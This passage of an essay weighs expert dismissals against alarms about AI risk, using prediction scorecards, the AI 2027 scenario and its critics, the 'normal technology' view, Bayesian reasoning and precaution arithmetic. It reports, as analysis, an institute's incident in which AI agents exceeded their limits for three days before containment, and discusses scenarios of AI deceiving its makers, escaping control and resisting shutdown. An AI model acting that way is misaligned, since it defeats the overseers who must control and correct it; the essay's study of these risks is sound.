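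| Ng, 2015 | Work on preventing it isn't productive yet | None; a claim about research | Training from human preferences, 2017 | Failed, after 2 years |
| Zador and LeCun, 2019 | AI will have no drive to dominate | Misbehaviour | No known case outside staged tests | Held |
| Zador and LeCun, 2019 | Robots will remain under human command | Failure of defences | Agents exceeded their limits for up to three days, without harm | Unresolved |
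| Tao, 2024 | In the near term, only experts or semi-experts can solve FrontierMath's hard problems | Capability | AI alone saturated a harder tier | Failed, in under 2 years |

Zador and LeCun's sentence about human command could reasonably be judged "failed", because read literally it stopped being true in July 2026. But they were writing about robot armies in a world war, and an agent misbehaving in a test is weak evidence about those.

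### Alarms with dates on them

By the same standard, a warning has failed if the event it predicted didn't happen by its deadline, but warnings with deadlines are hard to find. The two best-known public warnings of 2023, an open letter that called for a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement about extinction, gave no date for a disaster. A year without a disaster therefore can't refute them, and their signatories can't claim much credit for having been careful.

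Some older warnings were more specific. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, and that deadline is still open. In November 2014 Musk wrote in an online comment that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was in the five-year time frame, ten at most. He was discussing superintelligent programs that might escape onto the internet, and nothing of that kind had happened by November 2024. Ng and Etzioni were reacting to Musk's comment, among other warnings, and they were right about its timing.

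In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan is right.

GPT-2 is the standard example of a false alarm about AI. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the model in stages and published the full version that November, when it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay probably prevented little harm, because two graduate students had already published a copy of similar size in August. The alarm was false for GPT-2, but the dangers OpenAI listed did become real with later models, which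 write far better. The case therefore doesn't prove that such fears are always hype.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the most detailed warning about AI, has a year left before its predicted date. Published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, it describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its own research, builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027 and loses control of it. In one ending the machines kill nearly everybody in 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time. The authors presented the dates as plausible, not certain, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate was 2028.

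In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Todd's later figure was 70 to 90 per cent. Neither figure is much reassurance to anyone who found the scenario frightening. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of that pace it would take 49 months, until May 2029, and at 90 per cent it would take 36 months, until April 2028. These dates rest on the crude assumption of a constant pace, and the grades cover only what AI can do and how people use it. The events that would vindicate the alarm, in which an AI deceives its makers and then escapes their control, are predicted for dates that haven't arrived yet.

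Critics have gone after both the arithmetic and the story. A physicist who writes as "titotal" objected to the forecasting model behind the dates. In one version, AI keeps doubling the length of the tasks it can do, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

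If T is five months, AI can do infinitely long tasks after 50 months, almost regardless of how short its tasks were at the start. Such a model produces an early date because of the curve its authors chose, and the data hardly matter. The authors accepted some of the criticism, and a revised model at the end of 2025 gave later dates. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised an objection similar to Scharre's. In the story, the leading AI becomes almost all-powerful while everybody else's defences barely improve. Buterin argued that other people would have strong AI too, and would use it to protect their computers and their health.

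In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what the world would look like in 2026. Collier (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. This is a good reason to take his next story seriously, but the essay was mainly about technology and stopped before anything catastrophic happened.

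### The case that the worriers were right

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them wanted to talk about AI, and he wrote an article in Vox that treated this as a distraction from helping the world's poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, published on 15 April 2026, he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

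Matthews blames two rules of thumb. One was that if AI mattered so much, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. The other was a distaste for any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. Several people he met that weekend went on to build the field, including Chris Olah, who helped found Anthropic. Matthews also points out that in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that spending was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

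Matthews works for a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and he picked his examples after seeing how they turned out. He mentions a counterexample, the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists with a poor record. The main limit of his argument is that the worriers were right about AI improving quickly and mattering enormously, but he does not claim that events have confirmed their fears about catastrophe. He also still doubts forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth and of robot factories in the desert any time soon.

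*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) argues that people who distrust speculation and want clear empirical trends once had good reason to expect human-level AI to be far off. Now that there are such trends, Schubert isn't sure that caution still favours long timelines. Luu's rule, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, is that if something is already happening, people who say it never can are probably mistaken. Luu is hard to accuse of partisanship, because he has also checked futurists' predictions and found them generally wrong.

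### The case that AI is normal

The strongest sceptics no longer base their case on what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (15 April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) treats "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the question underlying most other disputes about AI.

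The reasoning rests on how inventions spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, separates four stages: new methods, such as language models; the products that companies build with them; early adoption; and the slow adaptation of everybody else. A benchmark measures only the first stage. A model can get nearly full marks on a mathematics test even if no hospital or court has changed how it works, and institutions have good reasons to move slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. That delay would also give people time to notice problems and fix them. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI with ordinary tools such as monitoring, audits and limited permissions, much as they control other dangerous systems.

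On this view, the saturated tests of 2026 do not undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They were also unwilling to count disappointment with a single product as support for it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they noted a surge of interest from people whom OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed. They found this strange, and asked how good the evidence for someone's view of where AI is heading could have been if one product could change it.

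A theory that fits both good and bad models may be hard to refute, and the guide concedes that each worldview can seem self-evident to its supporters. But the original essay made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that both will prove wrong. Its writer half agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs in 2035, but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. AI companies' revenue growth, which even the fast-progress forecasters underestimated, suggests that at least some adoption is faster than the comparison with electricity implies.

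The two camps have tried to find out where they differ. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of things they agreed on. They wrote that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that nobody had solved alignment (the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend), and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a much stronger AI, one that could do nearly everything people can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree about whether it will arrive soon and whether people could keep control of it.

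### Loss of control

Both sides expected AI systems to master the benchmarks, so another perfect score does little to settle who is right. The remaining links in the argument matter more, but there is much less evidence about them.

| Link | Has it had a real test? |
|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, in mathematics and hacking; not in every field |
| Production | Yes; companies already run very large numbers of copies |
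| Misbehaviour | Partly; mostly in tests with weakened safeguards |
| Failure of defences | Barely |
| Harm at the stated scale, up to extinction | No |

AISI's incident is about the closest the public record comes to a test of defences, and either camp can cite it. The institute contained the agents within roughly an hour of discovering them, using the ordinary tools that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it discovered them three days after the unsanctioned activity began. The same staff may be unable to stop a more capable agent that hides its activity or already has copies running elsewhere.

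Researchers can partly test this safely by letting models try to get past monitors in closed simulations. A full test would need an AI that keeps running after capable people have seriously tried to shut it down. As far as is publicly known, that has never happened, so predictions about how it would end remain untested.

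## How much a dismissal should change one's estimate

Nobody has had to keep control of an AI that seriously resists shutdown, so anyone judging the danger has to rely partly on what experts say. An expert's dismissal is evidence, and its strength depends on how often experts dismiss warnings that prove true compared with how often they dismiss false alarms.

### What one dismissal is worth

The likelihood ratio is the share of true warnings that experts dismiss divided by the share of false alarms they dismiss. If, for illustration, experts dismissed 30 per cent of true warnings and 80 per cent of false alarms, the ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375. At a ratio of 1, a dismissal should not change one's estimate. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more a dismissal should reassure people.

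Mazur's count of 18 true warnings and 13 false alarms can serve as a starting point. At the assumed rates, experts would dismiss 5.4 of the true warnings on average and 10.4 of the false ones. Of the 15.8 dismissed warnings, 34 per cent would be true, compared with 58 per cent of all 31. The general formula is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance that the warning is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A warning that starts at 5 per cent has odds of 1 to 19, and a dismissal takes it down to about 2 per cent.

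If experts look at a warning and don't dismiss it, that is also evidence that the warning is true. They don't dismiss 70 per cent of true warnings and 20 per cent of false ones, so the lack of a dismissal multiplies the odds that a warning is true by 3.5.

| Estimate before | After a dismissal | After experts decline to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 16% |
| 58% | 34% | 83% |
| 70% | 47% | 89% |

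People's actual starting estimates differ as widely as the first and last rows do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers about the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how much a dismissal should count and still reach very different estimates.

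Nobody knows the right inputs for a new technology. Mazur's 58 per cent describes old health scares, and nobody has measured how often experts dismiss true warnings or false ones. The result depends especially on the rate for true warnings. A dismissal cuts the estimate from 58 per cent to 8 per cent if experts dismiss 5 per cent of true warnings, but only to 55 per cent if they dismiss 70 per cent of them.

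Several dismissals should lower an estimate more than one does, but only if the experts reasoned separately. At the assumed rates, two independent dismissals would lower an estimate of 58 per cent to 16. If the second expert is repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 34, where the first dismissal left it. In the same study, 241 language models answered the question about existential risk, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among 241 separate opinions.

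### When an expert says "impossible"

Some experts offer a calculation instead of a bare opinion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for a mistake in the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if so. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. An expert who says "impossible" has set the chance of catastrophe to zero only for the case where the argument is sound, so the one-in-a-million chance from a flawed argument remains.

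One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals' papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Allowing for this chance of error hardly changes the estimate of an ordinary risk, which might go from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, but it matters when somebody claims to be nearly certain that a disaster won't happen.

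### Chains and alternative routes

Scharre counted four conditions that the story in *Slaughterbots* depends on. If a story depends on four independent conditions and each has a 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, so someone who doubts that exact story will usually be right.

The public mostly cares about the harm, though, and harm can come by other routes. If five independent routes lead to a similar harm and each has the same 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

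1 − (1 − 0.0625)⁵ ≈ 28 per cent

An expert could be right to call each of the five stories unlikely, and the public could still face a greater than one-in-four chance of the harm.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Routes often share links. If all five need the same three links and differ only in the fourth, the combined chance falls from 28 per cent to 12. The links within one chain also tend to hold or fail together, because a device that works well is easier to sell and harder to stop, so the chain is likelier than 6 per cent. Sceptics can abuse the method by cutting a story into more steps and giving each a modest-sounding chance. Multiplying ten steps at 80 per cent gives 11 per cent, which is too low if several steps follow almost automatically from the ones before. Campaigners can inflate the estimate by counting small variations of one story as separate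 routes.

### When precaution pays

When Fermi called a 10 per cent chance remote, Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if "we may die of it". According to *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Rabi said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him death was a remote possibility, meaning 10 per cent, he would get excited about it.

Rabi's point leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability of a harm, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution and A the part of the loss that the precaution would avoid. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(L − A), plus the cost C. The precaution pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

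pA > C

If a precaution costs $10 million and would avoid $1 billion of damage, it pays whenever the probability of that damage is above 1 per cent. A dismissal that lowers the estimate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent should not change the decision, even if it is good evidence. If the precaution costs $30 million, the threshold is 3 per cent, and the same dismissal is a good reason not to spend the money. Whether the precaution works matters as much as the size of the harm, because a useless precaution avoids no damage.

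Experts who dismiss a risk don't always consider how much would be lost if they were wrong. Around 2000, a team led by the physicist Wit Busza reviewed whether a new collider at Brookhaven, near New York, could crush the Earth into a stadium-sized ball of "strange matter". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that under one set of assumptions they put the risk below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of that size is equivalent to 1.2 million expected deaths. The figure was an upper limit, not a best guess, but it was still odd to call it comfortable. After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with the analysis, the team lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped offering a view on what risk was acceptable.

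In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies to AI the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He therefore puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk. He compares this to criminal trials, where the burden falls on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. For AI that could threaten humanity, he suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

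Price is right about attention, because studying a danger takes few resources. His rule is much less useful for judging precautions that require large sacrifices, which can include lives. For example, blocking a gene drive that would have stopped malaria might kill far more people than it saved.

### Losses too big to multiply

One objection is that the rule would justify anything if somebody imagined a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. The chance that he can do it is tiny, but he can always name a number of deaths large enough to make the expected loss exceed the value of the wallet.

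Price gives two replies. The first is to give weight to the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which the mugger lacks. The second is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, supports the second reply. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. But the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is only about ten times the cost of NotPetya, so these numbers don't show that experts see a 10 per cent chance of anything like extinction.

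Neither reply settles how small a probability must be before it can be ignored, and there seems to be no rule for this that most philosophers accept. Imagined gains cause the same problem as imagined losses. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modelled a planner who weighs extinction against an AI-driven economic boom. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might not build the AI at all if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The result reverses only if the benefits of extra wealth have no upper limit, because a large enough gain can then outweigh any chance of extinction. Anyone who rejects Pascal's mugging should be equally suspicious of counting on a gain that large.

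### "If and then"

Some philosophers object to discussing remote technologies in this way at all. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists who start with a technology that might be possible, drop the "if", and conclude that its consequences demand action now. His clearest example is ageing. The argument starts with the claim that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. It ends with the conclusion that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. Nordmann thought ethical concern was a scarce resource, and that people were wasting it on implausible futures while neglecting technologies that already existed.

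He named his examples in advance, so they make a fairer test than most collections of predictions. Three of them have aged very differently.

The first was a forecast about brain implants. Paralysed patients could then send a computer about 40 bits, or five letters, a minute, up from 2 bits in 2002. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann distrusted the extrapolation, and he was right about the date. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, June 2026) described a paralysed man who had used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaging 56 words a minute. That is about a third of the speed of natural conversation, which *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives as 160 words a minute.

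Nordmann also doubted that such machines would read thoughts, and this one doesn't. It picks up the man's attempts to speak from the part of the brain that controls the mouth. But Nordmann's list of "if and then" worries included privacy, and the implant's designers had to think about that before the device went into the man's home. They gave him a privacy mode for times when he doesn't want them to record him.

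The second example was molecular manufacturing, which enthusiasts expected within 20 to 50 years. It still looks remote, and a society that had spent the past two decades preparing for the resulting abundance would have wasted its time.

The third was Bostrom's 2006 remark that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Nordmann called this a reversal of the burden of proof and compared it to the tactics of creationists. Bostrom's 50-year period has 30 years left, but his advice to consider the possibility has aged well. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for AI that could do all economically valuable work, with dates from 2027 to 2047.

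Refusing to discuss incredible futures would have saved some effort on molecular factories but delayed discussion of AI by nearly two decades. Calling a future incredible is itself a dismissal and can be wrong like any other. People also have to imagine a future in some detail before they can estimate how likely it is, and a field that waits for certainty gets no ethical advice while it is still easy to change course. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

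In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Sven Ove Hansson takes a position closer to Nordmann's. He accepts far-fetched examples for testing moral principles, but thinks they can do harm in applied ethics by distracting from urgent problems. Armin Grunwald would let people speculate about future technologies as long as they make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering and don't call it applied ethics. These conditions seem sensible, and most advocacy scenarios would not meet them.

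The claim that concern is scarce can be tested, at least for the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias or about benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. There was weak evidence in one experiment that people thought those harms would be less serious, but a larger experiment did not replicate it.

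The experiments tested only a weak exposure, five headlines on a screen, and Nordmann was mainly worried about ethicists. Researchers' time and grant money are limited, and the experiments didn't measure either.

### Past panics and crying wolf

Examples chosen to fit an argument shouldn't change anyone's estimate, because people can find them whether or not the current warning is right, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. People often cite past fears of coffee, trains and electricity to conclude that fears about AI are just as silly, while others choose Rutherford's "moonshine" to support the opposite view.

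The old fears also differed in kind from the fear of human extinction. Some Victorian doctors, for example, thought that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. Coffee is a doubtful example for another reason, which is that Charles II's fear of coffee houses wasn't absurd. He tried to close London's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people spread sedition in them, and his brother lost the throne thirteen years later, though historians can argue about how much the coffee houses contributed.

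A better argument against raising alarms is that false ones make people trust later ones less. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier tornado warnings had been false. Warnings about new technology are far less routine, so the size of the effect may differ, but false ones probably reduce trust too.

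The precaution rule can include this cost. If a false alarm does damage K to the credibility of later warnings, raising the alarm pays when

pA > C + (1 − p)K

The earlier precaution costs $10 million and would avoid $1 billion in damage. If K is $20 million, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, so a 2 per cent chance of the damage no longer justifies the alarm. K applies mainly to public alarms, so the same danger may still justify preparing without one.

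Advocates can reduce K by giving their odds. Someone who proposes a precaution against a 5 per cent risk expects nothing to happen 19 times out of 20, and can say so beforehand. But it is hard to win support for a precaution while saying that it probably won't be needed.

### Competence and incentives

An incentive matters because it changes how often somebody would say the same thing whether or not it was true. If a company's spokesman would dismiss 95 per cent of false alarms and 90 per cent of true warnings about its product, his dismissal lowers the estimated chance that a warning is true only from 58 to 57 per cent. Similarly, a warning from a campaign group that raises money by sounding alarms should raise the estimate less than one from a group with no such incentive, while statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight.

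The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one said he was "appalled". The managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed during the launch, killing all seven crew members.

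Price reports that NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per shuttle launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman asked them after the *Challenger* accident, so the fairest test is the 110 flights that came later. *Columbia* and its crew were lost on one of them. Exactly one loss in 110 flights is more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

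It is often harder to tell whether an incentive leads people to dismiss a warning or to exaggerate it. Price criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that suggested talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Some executives may have those motives, but that doesn't explain why academics with no company to promote say the same thing, and an argument can be sound even if the person making it has a bad motive.

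Experts on both sides of the AI debate have gaps in their knowledge. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The least concerned tended to know the least about the ideas behind the warnings, and 63 per cent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. Concern may also lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

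### Questions for both sides

Six questions help in judging either a dismissal or an alarm:

- Which link does the speaker deny or assert? If somebody says only that a story is far-fetched, the sensible response is to ask which step fails and whether another route avoids it.
- What is the argument, and does it cover every method or only one design?
- Is that link within the speaker's own field?
- By what date? "Not in this decade" and "never" call for different preparations. An alarm without a date can keep an audience worried indefinitely.
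- What does the speaker gain if people believe it? The useful test is whether the same person would have said the same thing if the facts were different.
- What would change the speaker's mind? Etzioni answered this in advance with his list of canaries. An advocate should be able to name the opposite, such as a defence that works or a number of quiet years, that would make the danger look smaller.
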